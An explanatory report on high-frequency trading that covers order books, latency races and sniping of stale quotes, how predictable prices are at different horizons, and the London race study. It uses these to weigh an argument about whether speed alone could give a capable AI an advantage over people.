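# High-Frequency Trading and Whether Speed Still Pays When the Future Cannot Be Predicted

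## How fast trading works and what it is said to show

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which firms react to events within millionths or thousandths of a second and usually hold what they buy only briefly. It spread as exchanges moved from trading floors to computers, and it now accounts for a large part of trading in shares and futures. Some people who write about artificial intelligence are interested in HFT because some firms profit from it almost every day, even though hardly anyone can predict where a share will trade next year.

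The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when expert intuition deserves trust. They listed predicting the future value of individual shares among the tasks with practically no "validity", meaning a stable link between the cues an expert can see and what happens afterwards. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on their finding to discuss how far machines might outdo people. Tomorrow's price is hardly easier to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, point out that very few people know it better than a well-traded market does, because anyone who trades on a piece of knowledge moves the price and so uses up the profit. The price then follows something close to a random walk, a series of steps whose direction nobody can predict.

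*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites a remark by the chief executive of Virtu, a well-known HFT firm, that around 51 to 52 per cent of its trades make money. With enough trades, a firm that knows very little about any single one can still be fairly confident of making money on the day. If every trade wins or loses the same amount and no trade affects another, a firm with a success rate of 51.5 per cent that makes 100 trades a day loses money on more than a third of days. A firm that makes 10,000 trades a day expects 300 more winners than losers, with a standard deviation of about 100, so it loses money only when the result falls three standard deviations short, roughly once in 750 days. Real trades differ in size and tend to go wrong together, so no firm's record will be quite this smooth.

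The arithmetic does not show where the extra one or two per cent comes from. How speed could produce it depends on what an exchange does with an order.

### A small order book

A modern exchange is a computer system that receives messages from traders. The basic message is a limit order, which names a share, a quantity, a direction (buy or sell) and the worst price the sender will accept. If someone on the other side already offers an acceptable price, the exchange makes a trade. If not, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers, until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it.

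Take an invented share whose tick, the smallest step by which its price may change, is one penny. At some moment its book looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Owner | Place in the queue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | £10.02 | 500 | Firm D | 1 |
| Sell | £10.01 | 200 | Firm A | 1 |
| Sell | £10.01 | 300 | Firm B | 2 (arrived 7 microseconds after A) |
| Buy | £9.99 | 200 | Firm A | 1 |
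| Buy | £9.98 | 600 | Firm C | 1 |

The best available price is £10.01 for buyers and £9.99 for sellers. The two-pence gap is the bid-ask spread.

Now an investor sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to £10.02 each. The exchange fills it by price-time priority, taking the lowest-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest first. Firm A sells its 200 shares and firm B sells 100, all at £10.01, because a trade takes place at the price of the standing offer. Firm D sells nothing, however long its offer has been waiting, because its price is higher. If the investor had wanted only 200 shares, firm B would have sold nothing either, because its offer arrived seven microseconds after firm A's at the same price.

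Firm A is a market maker because it offers both to buy and to sell. If a second investor now sells 200 shares to A at £9.99, A has bought back at £9.99 what it sold at £10.01. It has earned £4 and owns the same number of shares as at the start, without needing to predict next year's price. But if the price rises after A sells and before it buys back, the £4 can turn into a loss. This is most likely when the investor who bought from A knew something that A did not, and economists call such losses adverse selection.

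Some of the danger comes from public news. Suppose an announcement lifts the share's value to £10.05 while firm A is still offering 200 shares at £10.01. The offer is now a stale quote, and £8 is at stake, four pence on each share. Firm A sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send messages to buy, which traders call sniping. The £8 goes to the firm whose message reaches the exchange first. The outcome therefore depends on each firm's latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of the firm's response at the exchange.

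An exchange processes messages about each share one at a time, so one firm is served first even when several see the same news at the same moment and own identical equipment. A trader's message first reaches a gateway, which checks it and translates it into the exchange's internal format. A sequencer then merges the streams from many gateways into a single line for each share. The matching engine takes messages from that line one at a time, even if a million arrived at the same instant. For each message, it makes a trade or updates the book, then reports the result to the traders involved and to the public data feed. Aquilina and colleagues guess that most computer science undergraduates could program an order book after a semester or two. The hard part is handling huge and uneven bursts of messages with almost no delay and no breakdowns.

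### From seconds to nanoseconds

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial transactions. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), HFT firms had taken over market making on most venues. These firms then competed over ever smaller units of time. Around 2010 traders commonly measured speed in milliseconds; by 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, they measured it in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In the London share trading that these economists examined, the winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

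People need at least a full second to recognise a danger and react to it, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*. Very simple reactions, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, take about a quarter of a second, which is still far too slow to compete with trading programs. If that one second lasted a whole day, a millisecond would last about a minute and a half, and the winning margin in a typical London race would be less than one second. People therefore make their decisions before the race, when they write the programs, choose the signals and set the limits on risk, and the programs then do the trading.

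At this scale, distance matters as much as computing. Light covers only 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 5 to 10 microseconds, so a firm whose computers are across town is too far away to compete. Firms therefore rent space for their servers beside the exchange's own, which is called co-location. They also link distant markets by microwave relay and build trading rules directly into hardware. In Tokyo, practically all fast traders co-locate. According to *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), a statistical report by Japan's Financial Services Agency, high-speed traders send about three quarters of all share orders from co-located servers and less than one per cent from anywhere else.

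### How much trading is high-frequency, and what kind

HFT is one part of algorithmic trading, which covers any use of a computer program to choose, time or route orders. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares may use a program to split the purchase into small orders and spread them over the day. This is algorithmic trading but not HFT, because the fund plans to keep the shares for years and gains little from trading a microsecond faster.

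Public market data do not name the traders, which makes HFT hard to identify. Researchers have often used stand-ins, such as the ratio of shares quoted to shares traded. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) object that these stand-ins mix HFT with other algorithmic trading. The stand-ins also do not separate firms that supply liquidity, by posting offers for others to accept, from firms that demand it, by accepting offers already in the book. One rare data set that does identify HFT firms covers 120 Nasdaq stocks in 2009. In that data set, HFT firms were on the demanding side of 33 per cent of the volume and on the supplying side of 25 per cent. A trade between two HFT firms counts in both figures, so their sum overstates the share of volume that involved HFT firms.

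Japan has better information than most countries because its law has required high-speed traders to register since 2018. At the end of June 2025, 55 were registered. The Financial Services Agency reports that from January 2024 to June 2025 they accounted for between 32 and 37 per cent of monthly share trading by value on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and for roughly 35 to 50 per cent of trading in futures and options on the Osaka Exchange. They also placed about 75 per cent of Tokyo's orders and made about 85 per cent of its cancellations, which is consistent with firms that keep revising their standing offers and trade on only a few of them.

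Figures for other markets are older or rougher. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts HFT at just over half of American share trading and at 24 to 43 per cent in Europe. The European range is wide because the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, used two definitions. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains that ESMA found 24 per cent of the value traded when it counted only firms that specialise in HFT, and 43 per cent when it looked at how each firm behaved in each stock, which also captured the fast trading desks inside investment banks. Those numbers describe 100 stocks in May 2013, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *ESMA* (2014). The Japanese figure of about a third is the safest to use in the rest of this report, though it covers only one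 country and depends on one legal definition.

Accounts of HFT usually name two main sources of income, and the small order book contains both. One is market making, in which a firm earns the spread by standing ready to buy and sell. The other is latency arbitrage, in which a firm profits from public information by trading against stale quotes before their owners cancel them. By the Japanese regulator's classification, market making makes up around 15 per cent of high-speed traders' share trading by value, and arbitrage of all kinds another 15 per cent. Some 45 per cent is "directional", or betting on which way a price will move, and the remaining quarter falls under other strategies. These are shares of trading, not profit, and a firm can earn far more per pound traded from one strategy than from another. Even so, a good deal of HFT seems to involve forecasts, if only very short ones.

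### The argument from trading to AI

Both sides of the debate over whether limits on prediction would hold back a very capable AI bring up the stock market. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that an AI could seize control through superior long-range strategy. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *there is no hard takeoff*, mocks the idea that a big enough model trained on past prices would make its owner master of the economy. He observes that every hedge fund is already trying this, and that any such model would also have to predict all the other computers in the market. A common reply is that unpredictability is a problem for people too. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes this point by replacing "superintelligence" with "humans" in the argument from chaos, which would then show that humans are impossible.

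High-frequency trading seems to give that reply a working example. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Limits on prediction bind every competitor, human or machine.
2. HFT firms face such limits and still profit from speed.
3. So limits that all competitors share need not remove the advantage that one of them has over another.
4. So a fast AI could keep an advantage over slower people, even in matters where it can see no further ahead than they can.

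Both sides of the debate can grant Step 1. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* defends a strong form of it, arguing that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it makes large-scale motion unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence can remove this uncertainty. These limits apply to everyone, but Sotala argues that people may be well short of them, in which case an AI might forecast better. The argument from trading doesn't depend on better forecasts. It concerns whether speed alone would be enough if the AI forecast no better than its rivals.

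The other three steps each need evidence. Step 2 needs trading records that show how much HFT firms earn, how much of that comes from speed and how much from good forecasts of the next few seconds, and what remains after they have paid for microwave links and servers. Step 3 is only the claim that an advantage "need not" disappear, so a single clear case would establish it. But we can learn how large an advantage survives, and for how long, only from markets where rivals have bought fast machines of their own. Step 4 concerns contests outside the exchange. An exchange processes messages strictly in order of arrival and rewards whoever comes first, many thousands of times a day. Step 4 therefore needs evidence about the contests in which an AI would actually meet people, and how far they reward an early answer in the same way.

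## What can be forecast, and for how long

The argument from trading to AI starts from the difficulty of forecasting prices. That difficulty depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches, but it does not grow steadily with distance. Prices are partly predictable over the next five seconds, hardly at all over the next week, and perhaps partly again over the next five years.

### Why next week's price is hard to forecast

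Prices are hard to forecast, according to the efficient-market hypothesis, because they already reflect the available information. Suppose a company's shares will be worth £12 if a merger goes through and £8 if it fails, and traders put the chance of success at 50 per cent. Leaving aside interest and risk, the shares should trade at £10. News about the merger will move the price, but nobody can say in advance which way. If traders knew that tomorrow's news would raise the chance to 60 per cent, they would already be paying £10.40.

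The economist Paul Samuelson gave this reasoning a mathematical form in 1965. Let V be the share's eventual worth, and let today's price, P₀ = E₀[V], be the best estimate of V from everything known today. Tomorrow's price, P₁ = E₁[V], will be a new estimate that includes tomorrow's news. Today's best guess of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate, so E₀[P₁] = P₀. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. It is less restrictive than a random walk with independent steps, because it rules out forecasts of direction but not of size. Traders may know that a price will jump on the day of a court verdict without knowing whether it will rise or fall.

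Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist, turned the idea into a programme of tests. In a 1970 survey, he distinguished three versions of the hypothesis. In the weak form, nobody can systematically beat the market by studying past prices. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, and the strong form to private information as well. Sniping a stale quote is a small breach of the semi-strong form, because the sniper profits from public news.

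Early tests found little that a forecaster could use. Fama reported in 1965 that past returns helped to predict daily, weekly and monthly returns on large American shares, according to *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. But past returns explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in an individual share's returns, and trading costs would probably have wiped out any profit. Prices also adjust quickly to news. When 88 American companies announced that they would start paying dividends, their shares rose by about 5 per cent around the announcement and showed no significant abnormal movement in the twelve trading days before or after. Researchers have found exceptions, most notably that prices tend to keep drifting after companies report their earnings.

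Fama also recognised that to show a strategy earns too much, a researcher has to know how much it should earn, because investors expect a reward for bearing risk. High returns may mean that prices did not reflect some information, or only that the researcher misjudged the normal reward. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and it becomes serious at longer horizons. It hardly matters over a day, when a normal return of, say, 8 per cent a year comes to 0.03 per cent. Over five years, the normal return is a large part of what the researcher is trying to explain.

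### The long run

It seems natural that five years should be harder to forecast than five days. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, found evidence to the contrary by asking whether share prices move too much. If a price is the best forecast of a share's future dividends, then the value of the dividends that investors eventually receive equals the price plus a forecast error. A good forecast leaves errors that have nothing to do with the forecast itself, so the variances add up:

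variance of realised value = variance of price + variance of forecast error

Prices should therefore vary less than the value of the dividends that follow. Shiller compared the two for American shares from 1871 to 1979, discounting future dividends at a constant rate, and found that prices varied far more. Prices that swing too widely tend to swing back, which makes them partly predictable. Later returns tend to be low when prices are high relative to dividends, and high when prices are relatively low.

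The effect appears stronger at longer horizons. In regressions reproduced by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the ratio of dividends to prices explains 15 per cent of the variation in the market's returns above safe interest one year ahead, 37 per cent three years ahead and 60 per cent five years ahead. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), the Academy's summary of the prize for the public, states that nobody can predict whether share and bond prices will rise or fall this week or next, but that their general direction over three to five years is fairly foreseeable. Fama and Shiller shared the prize with Lars Peter Hansen, whose statistical methods helped to test explanations of both findings.

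Economists still disagree about how to interpret Shiller's findings. Early critics objected that his original test was valid only if prices and dividends fluctuated around a stable trend. In 1987, Shiller and John Campbell ran a test that dropped this assumption, and the simple theory failed again. A deeper disagreement comes from the joint-hypothesis problem. Investors may demand a higher return in bad times, when they can least afford losses. If so, the forecastable part of returns is compensation for risk. Or investors may be too optimistic in good times, while limits on borrowing stop better-informed traders from betting against them on a large enough scale. The committee thought it too early to say how much each explanation accounts for.

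The 60 per cent figure is also somewhat doubtful. A century of data contains only twenty separate five-year periods, and the dividend ratio moves so slowly that standard statistical tests can overstate its predictive power. Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, judge that predictability over medium and long horizons is small where it exists at all, and depends heavily on the shares, predictors and years a researcher picks.

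There is decent but disputed evidence that the market as a whole can be roughly forecast over the long run. There is also evidence that shares of small companies, and shares that are cheap relative to the accounting value of the business, have earned more on average. None of this lets anyone forecast the price of a particular share on a particular date. Fast traders have no advantage in using these forecasts, because a dividend ratio that changes over months is just as useful to someone who looks it up on paper.

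Few professional investors have turned long-run forecasts into lasting success. Research has generally not found that mutual funds earn more than their risk would justify, and after fees they often earn less. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the few successful specialised funds often rely on the patterns in small and cheap companies. Some funds do have long records of success, but luck alone would produce some of them. If 10,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about ten would beat it ten years in a row. Telling a skilled fund from a lucky one takes either a very long record or gains too large for chance to explain.

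### The next few seconds

At very short horizons the evidence for predictability is much stronger. Some of the best comes from two securities that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: the E-mini, a futures contract that trades near Chicago, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade on exchanges in New Jersey. Over a day, an hour or even a minute, their prices move together almost perfectly. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used data for 2011 to measure the correlation over shorter intervals. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two prices always moved in step, and 0 that their movements were unrelated. The median correlation was about 0.10 over 10 milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond.

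The collapse occurs because the futures and the fund trade on separate order books in different places. On the afternoon of 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points, or roughly 0.2 per cent, before the fund's price reacted. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, gives the distance between the two markets as 1,180 kilometres, which light needs at least 3.94 milliseconds to cover. Distance is only part of the reason, because somebody must also notice the jump and send an order before the second price can change. When Cramton and colleagues adjusted the clocks for the travel time, the correlation over one millisecond stayed close to zero.

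During that gap, anyone who has seen the futures price jump can forecast the fund's next move with great confidence. In this one pair, such gaps opened about a thousand times a day and were worth perhaps $75 million a year. A trader who looked only at the fund's own past prices might have found no pattern. As firms became faster between 2005 and 2011, the two prices took fewer milliseconds to align, but in every year they were uncorrelated over short enough intervals.

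A share's own recent trades and quotes can also help predict its returns. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues collected every trade and every change in the best quotes for 101 large American shares in 2019 and 2020. They used these data to build 117 predictors, such as the recent balance of buying and selling. They trained standard machine-learning programs on five days of data at a time and tested them on the following day. For the median share, the programs explained about 10 per cent of the variation in returns over the next five seconds and 4 per cent over the next 30 seconds. Over five seconds, they predicted the direction of the price correctly about 64 per cent of the time.

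An R² of 10 per cent, meaning that the forecast explains 10 per cent of the variation, shrinks the typical forecast error by only 5 per cent. That can still be valuable to a firm that trades thousands of times a day, but not all of it can be turned into profit. The economists compared the average price of upcoming trades with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, so a program could score well partly by forecasting which side of the spread the next trades would fall on. A trader who has to pay the spread may gain nothing from that. This may partly explain why the highest scores came from low-priced shares, for which a one-cent tick is a large percentage move. Ford, at about $8, reached 48 per cent.

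Predictability also fades very quickly. For Intel, which the economists chose as a typical case, returns were predictable only about three minutes ahead. A delay of 10 milliseconds between the data and the start of the forecast period cut the R² for five-second returns from 14 to 2.5 per cent. Most of the predictable movement apparently happened within those 10 milliseconds, much faster than a person could react.

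More sophisticated methods made much less difference. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did about as well as a neural network or a restricted linear formula. Only plain, unrestricted regression did clearly worse. All the methods used the same data, so the comparison doesn't show what better data or a much more capable forecaster might achieve. Some designers keep their models small so that they can produce forecasts in time. *Event History Over Scale* (2026) describes a forecasting network with just 7,203 adjustable numbers that uses the 128 most recent events in the order book.

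Using a different method, Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2022) also found that predictability fades, in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*. They measured time in order-book events, such as a new order or a cancellation, and tested neural networks on ten Nasdaq shares against a benchmark based only on how often prices had risen, fallen or stayed the same in the past. For most of the shares, at least one network beat the benchmark up to 50 events ahead, at 99 per cent confidence. At 1,000 events ahead, no network beat it for any share. For Apple, whose order book changed more than a million times a day, the furthest horizon at which a network beat the benchmark was 30 events, or little more than half a second. For the retailer Qurate, whose shares traded much less, it was 200 events, or about 40 seconds.

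Short-term signals also appear in whole markets and outside the United States. Aleti, Bollerslev and Siggaard (2025), in *Intraday Market Return Predictability Culled from the Factor Zoo*, find that the recent returns of many different portfolios help predict the whole market's intraday returns. In Shenzhen, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, used orders priced at the best available offer as a marker of fast trading. Prices tended to move in the direction of these orders over every horizon from a tenth of a second to ten minutes. Ten minutes is longer than the three found for Intel, but the two results measure different things. The Shenzhen orders may reveal what the traders already knew, and may themselves push the price.

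### Why a fresher price helps even in a random walk

Even if none of these signals existed and prices followed a pure random walk, speed would still be useful because it would help traders know the current price.

Take a trader whose latest price is d seconds old and who wants to forecast the price h seconds from now. In a random walk, the best forecast is the last price seen. The forecast will miss whatever movement happened during the delay and whatever movement is still to come. These movements are independent, so their variances add. If σ² is the variance of the price change over one second, then:

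error variance = σ² × (d + h)

The typical error is the square root of this, σ√(d + h).

The price of a share with an annual volatility of 20 per cent typically moves by about that much over a year. American exchanges open for 6.5 hours on about 252 days a year, or 5.9 million seconds. Volatility grows with the square root of time, because variance grows in proportion to time. The share's volatility over one second is therefore 20 per cent divided by the square root of 5.9 million (about 2,430), which is 0.0082 per cent, or 0.82 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The table compares a trader who sees prices one millisecond late with one who sees them one second late.

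| Forecast horizon | Typical error, 1-millisecond delay | Typical error, 1-second delay | Slower trader's error as a multiple of the faster trader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.026 basis points | 0.82 basis points | 32 |
| 1 second | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 1 minute | 6.38 | 6.43 | 1.008 |
| 1 trading day | 126 | 126 | 1.00002 |
| 1 year | 2,000 (20 per cent) | 2,000 (20 per cent) | 1.0000001 |

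In every row, the faster trader knows about the same 0.999 seconds of price movement that the slower trader has not yet seen. As the horizon lengthens, that fixed advantage shrinks relative to the movement that neither can foresee. A trader who buys at a price one second out of date, after the true price has risen by 0.8 basis points, can expect to gain that amount whether the sale comes a moment later or next year. A quick sale earns the gain with little risk, but over a year the price typically swings 2,000 basis points in either direction. This is one reason for HFT firms to hold positions briefly and repeat the trade many times.

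Delays this long, and longer, occur in practice. Guo and colleagues report that the trading apps of Chinese retail investors refresh the order book only every three to six seconds, while fast firms rebuild it from the full stream of messages. In one example, the book for the battery maker CATL changed 22 times within 50 milliseconds. At 20 per cent volatility, a price that is three seconds old typically differs from the current price by 1.4 basis points.

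Real prices move in ticks, not as smoothly as the formula assumes. On a £10 share with a one-penny tick, the smallest move is 10 basis points. A random walk would need to make a move of that size about once every two and a half minutes to produce 20 per cent annual volatility. Being one second late would then usually cost nothing, but about one time in 150 it would cost a full tick. The calculation also assumes that all of the year's movement happens during trading hours, although some of it happens overnight.

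A pure random-walk model probably understates the value of speed because it leaves out short-lived signals. Under the model's formula, a delay of 10 milliseconds adds only 0.2 per cent to the error variance of a five-second forecast, but in the Intel data the same delay removed about four fifths of the predictability. HFT firms therefore have two advantages over slower traders. They have more current information, and they can partly predict prices over the next few seconds or minutes.

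Neither advantage helps a firm forecast prices a year ahead. Steady profits from HFT are evidence of an advantage at short horizons, and firms could earn the same profits with no idea where prices would be in twelve months. In the random-walk example, a firm that sees prices one millisecond late and an investor who reads them in the next day's newspaper would both miss next year's price by about 20 per cent.

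## How traders profit from out-of-date prices

A trader can profit from knowing the new price only if someone will still trade at the old one. Market makers give fast rivals that chance whenever news arrives, because the market makers' offers stay in the order book until they are cancelled.

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 trades in New Jersey at about $112 a share, and a market maker there is offering 1,000 shares at $112.01. In Chicago, a burst of buying lifts the S&P 500 futures price by 0.2 per cent, about as much as it jumped on the afternoon of 9 August 2011. The fund's shares are now worth about $112.22, but the offer at $112.01 is still in the order book. Ten trading firms, including the market maker, learn of the jump and respond to it using equally fast microwave links and computers. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. The other nine each send an order to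 buy 1,000 shares at $112.01, to be filled at once or cancelled.

All ten messages reach the exchange within a few millionths of a second, and the exchange processes them one at a time. If it processes a buy order first, that firm gets 1,000 shares for about $210 less than they are worth. The firm can sell futures in Chicago to lock in the gain, or wait a moment and sell the shares at their new price. The other eight buyers are notified that their orders failed, and the market maker that it was too late to cancel. The market maker avoids the loss only if the exchange processes its message first, which happens one time in ten.

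Nobody in this race has secret information. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a lecture on the design of markets, accepts that traders may earn money by knowing something that others do not. But news that everyone sees at the same moment should get into prices without anyone earning money from it. On a modern exchange somebody does, because the exchange always serves one firm first, even when all the firms are equally fast.

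Traders also race to exploit stale prices outside futures and funds. In 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, American shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a large enough price change on one venue could make offers on all the others stale. Similar races take place between options and the shares they are based on, and between government bonds that mature on slightly different dates.

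### How sniping widens the spread

Because rivals sometimes snipe their offers, market makers charge a wider bid-ask spread. Cramton and colleagues built a model to work out how wide the spread needs to be. In the model, a public signal that moves in jumps reveals a share's exact value, and a firm can always sell the share for that value. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately.

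One of N equally fast firms acts as the market maker. It offers to sell at half a spread above the share's value and to buy at half a spread below it. The other N − 1 firms wait for a jump large enough to make one of these offers worth sniping. When no firm would gain by changing roles, the spread satisfies this condition:

λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

- s is the bid-ask spread, so each investor pays s/2 more, or receives s/2 less, than the share is worth.
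- λ_invest is the average number of investors who arrive per minute.
- λ_jump is the average number of jumps in value per minute.
- J is the size of a jump, whether up or down.
- Pr(J > s/2) is the proportion of jumps that are larger than half the spread. Smaller jumps leave nothing to snipe.
- E[J − s/2 | J > s/2] is the average gain from sniping one share after a jump of that kind.

The left side is what investors pay the market maker per minute, and the right side is the total prize for sniping per minute. The two must be equal because the market maker could choose to snipe instead. It loses N − 1 races out of every N, so sniping costs it (N − 1)/N of the prize. It also gives up the 1/N of the prize that it could have won as a sniper. Investors' payments have to cover both amounts, which add up to one whole prize. If they covered less, the firm would earn more by sniping than by making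 offers.

The share in the earlier order book is worth £10.00, and the best offers are £9.99 and £10.01, so s is 2p. Suppose its value jumps twice a minute on average, half the time by 1p and half the time by 5p, and four investors arrive per minute. A sniper gains nothing from a 1p jump, which only brings the value to the edge of the spread, but gains 4p from a 5p jump. The prize for sniping is therefore 2 × ½ × 4p = 4p per minute. Investors pay 4 × 1p = 4p per minute, so a spread of 2p satisfies the condition.

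With five firms, the market maker collects 4p per minute from investors and loses four races out of five, which costs it an average of 3.2p per minute and leaves it with 0.8p. Each of the four snipers wins one race in five and also earns 0.8p. The snipers take their money from what the market maker collected, so all five firms' profits come from investors. These figures exclude the cost of computers and microwave links, on which the firms may spend much of their gains.

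If two investors arrived per minute, fewer customers would share the cost of sniping, and the spread would have to rise to 3.3p. With eight investors per minute, it would fall to 1.2p. Sniping therefore adds most to the spread in shares that few investors trade but that often react to public news.

### The London races

The model explains how sniping can be profitable but not how much money traders make from it. Researchers had trouble measuring this because ordinary market data record only messages that change the order book. The data include successful purchases but omit orders that arrive a moment too late and failed attempts to cancel. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary from an American economics institute, compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers, which makes it hard to know whether there was a race.

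Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used its legal powers to obtain the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina and colleagues received 2.2 billion of them, covering the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The exchange had recorded, to the microsecond, when each message reached the outer edge of its network. This was the right place to time a race between firms, because they can't control a message after that point.

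The economists counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against, or cancel, offers in the same share at the same price. At least one had to try to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. The economists therefore used a window that averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

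They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one per minute, in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged 70 a day. If messages had arrived independently and at random, a typical FTSE 100 share would have had two within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day.

The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, the median was 46 and the average was 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays at its gateways reversed the order. All the races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of the day's trading volume.

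Most races were worth very little. The economists valued each race by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about £2, or half a tick per share, and the median race was worth nothing. About 20 per cent of races showed a loss after a tenth of a second, and 29 per cent after ten seconds. The signals that set off real races are evidently less reliable than the perfect signal in the model.

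Even so, the daily total was steadier than the gain from a single race. The gain from one FTSE 100 race had a standard deviation of about £18, nine times the average gain. But a firm that won a fifth of the roughly 54,000 races each day could expect about £21,000, with a standard deviation of only £1,900 if the races were independent. They were not fully independent, so the true standard deviation was higher. The actual total gain for all firms and all 350 shares was still positive on each of the 43 days, ranging from £82,000 to £272,000.

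The top three firms won about 55 per cent of races, and the top six won 82 per cent. In 87 per cent of races, the first firm to miss out was also one of these six, as one would expect if a few similarly fast firms kept racing each other. The six did 80 per cent of the buying and selling against standing offers in races, but had posted only 42 per cent of the offers that traders took. Four of the six were mainly snipers, taking five times as much as they supplied. The most common trade in a race was between one of these four and a participant outside the top six.

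When others took a trader's offer in a race, the trader lost an average of 1.8 basis points on the trade, measured ten seconds later. On trades outside races, traders made 0.2 basis points when others took their offers. The six fastest firms lost almost as much as everyone else when others took their offers in a race.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. As a share of trading outside races, they came to 0.53 basis points. The second figure is closer to the model, in which investors bear the cost. An investor typically paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, measured from the midpoint, so removing sniping could cut that cost by about 17 per cent. This assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on the whole saving and that the tick is small enough for prices to adjust. Where the tick is too large, market makers might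 instead offer more shares at the same price.

### From London to $5 billion

Sniping in British shares was worth about £60 million a year between 2014 and 2018, or 0.42 basis points of the value traded. Aquilina and colleagues applied the same rate to the roughly $114 trillion of shares traded on exchanges worldwide in 2018 and got $4.8 billion, the source of the widely quoted figure of $5 billion a year. The estimate is $2.3 billion if the time window for a race is 50 microseconds and $8.4 billion if it is 3 milliseconds. In 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy and prices unusually volatile, the central estimate was $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

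Across the 43 days in London, differences in trading volume explained 81 per cent of the variation in race profits, which gives some support for using a constant rate. It is much less certain that the London rate holds in other countries. The three big American exchange groups account for about 58 per cent of the global total, and Britain for about 2 per cent. The range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion does not cover this uncertainty, because it comes from varying the definition of a race while still using London as the model for everywhere else.

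The true figure could be higher or lower. American shares trade on more venues than British shares do, which creates more chances for an offer to become stale. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and trading away from exchanges. But some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volume figures, which could make the estimate too high, because nobody can snipe in an auction that fills all its orders together.

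One comparison suggests that American rates may be higher. Cramton and colleagues estimated $75 million a year for S&P 500 futures and a single fund, which is not far below the estimate for all British shares. But their figure is what a hypothetical trader could have earned, while the British estimate is based on races that took place. A second check by Aquilina and colleagues, using data on spreads around the world, gave about $6 billion. This check applies London's 17 per cent to every other market, so it is not independent evidence.

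### The industry's objections

In *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”* (2020), FIA EPTA, an association of 28 European trading firms, replied in detail to the first version of the London study. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the association's members trade this way and Budish has long argued for redesigning exchanges. The later version of the study contains evidence on several of the association's points, though the economists do not present it as a reply.

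In most races, the owner of the offer never tried to cancel it. FIA EPTA takes this as a sign that the owner was content to trade, and would count only the roughly 30 per cent of races that include an attempt to cancel. But the owners who didn't try to cancel lost money on average, so it seems unlikely that they were happy to trade. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that many were slow, and learned that their offer had been taken before they realised it was out of date. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in only 8 per cent of the races involving their offers, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. When the economists required an attempt to cancel but allowed 3 milliseconds for a race, they found about 85 per cent as many races as in their main count. Their explanation is plausible, but they call it a best guess and had no data from the slower firms' own systems to confirm it.

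FIA EPTA also objects to valuing a race at the midpoint, because nobody can be sure of trading there. The average FTSE 100 race earned 1.2 basis points, but half the spread was a little over 3, so a winner who had to pay it again to get out would lose about 2 overall. Aquilina and colleagues answer that snipers often post offers of their own and can wait for someone to accept them. Snipers also win about as many races to buy as to sell, so many positions cancel out. Positions probably do cancel out at large firms, but the economists could not check this, because a firm may close its position on another exchange. They also ignored trading fees, reasoning that a fee only passes part of the prize to the exchange. London's fee for taking an offer was at most 0.15 basis points for the busiest traders.

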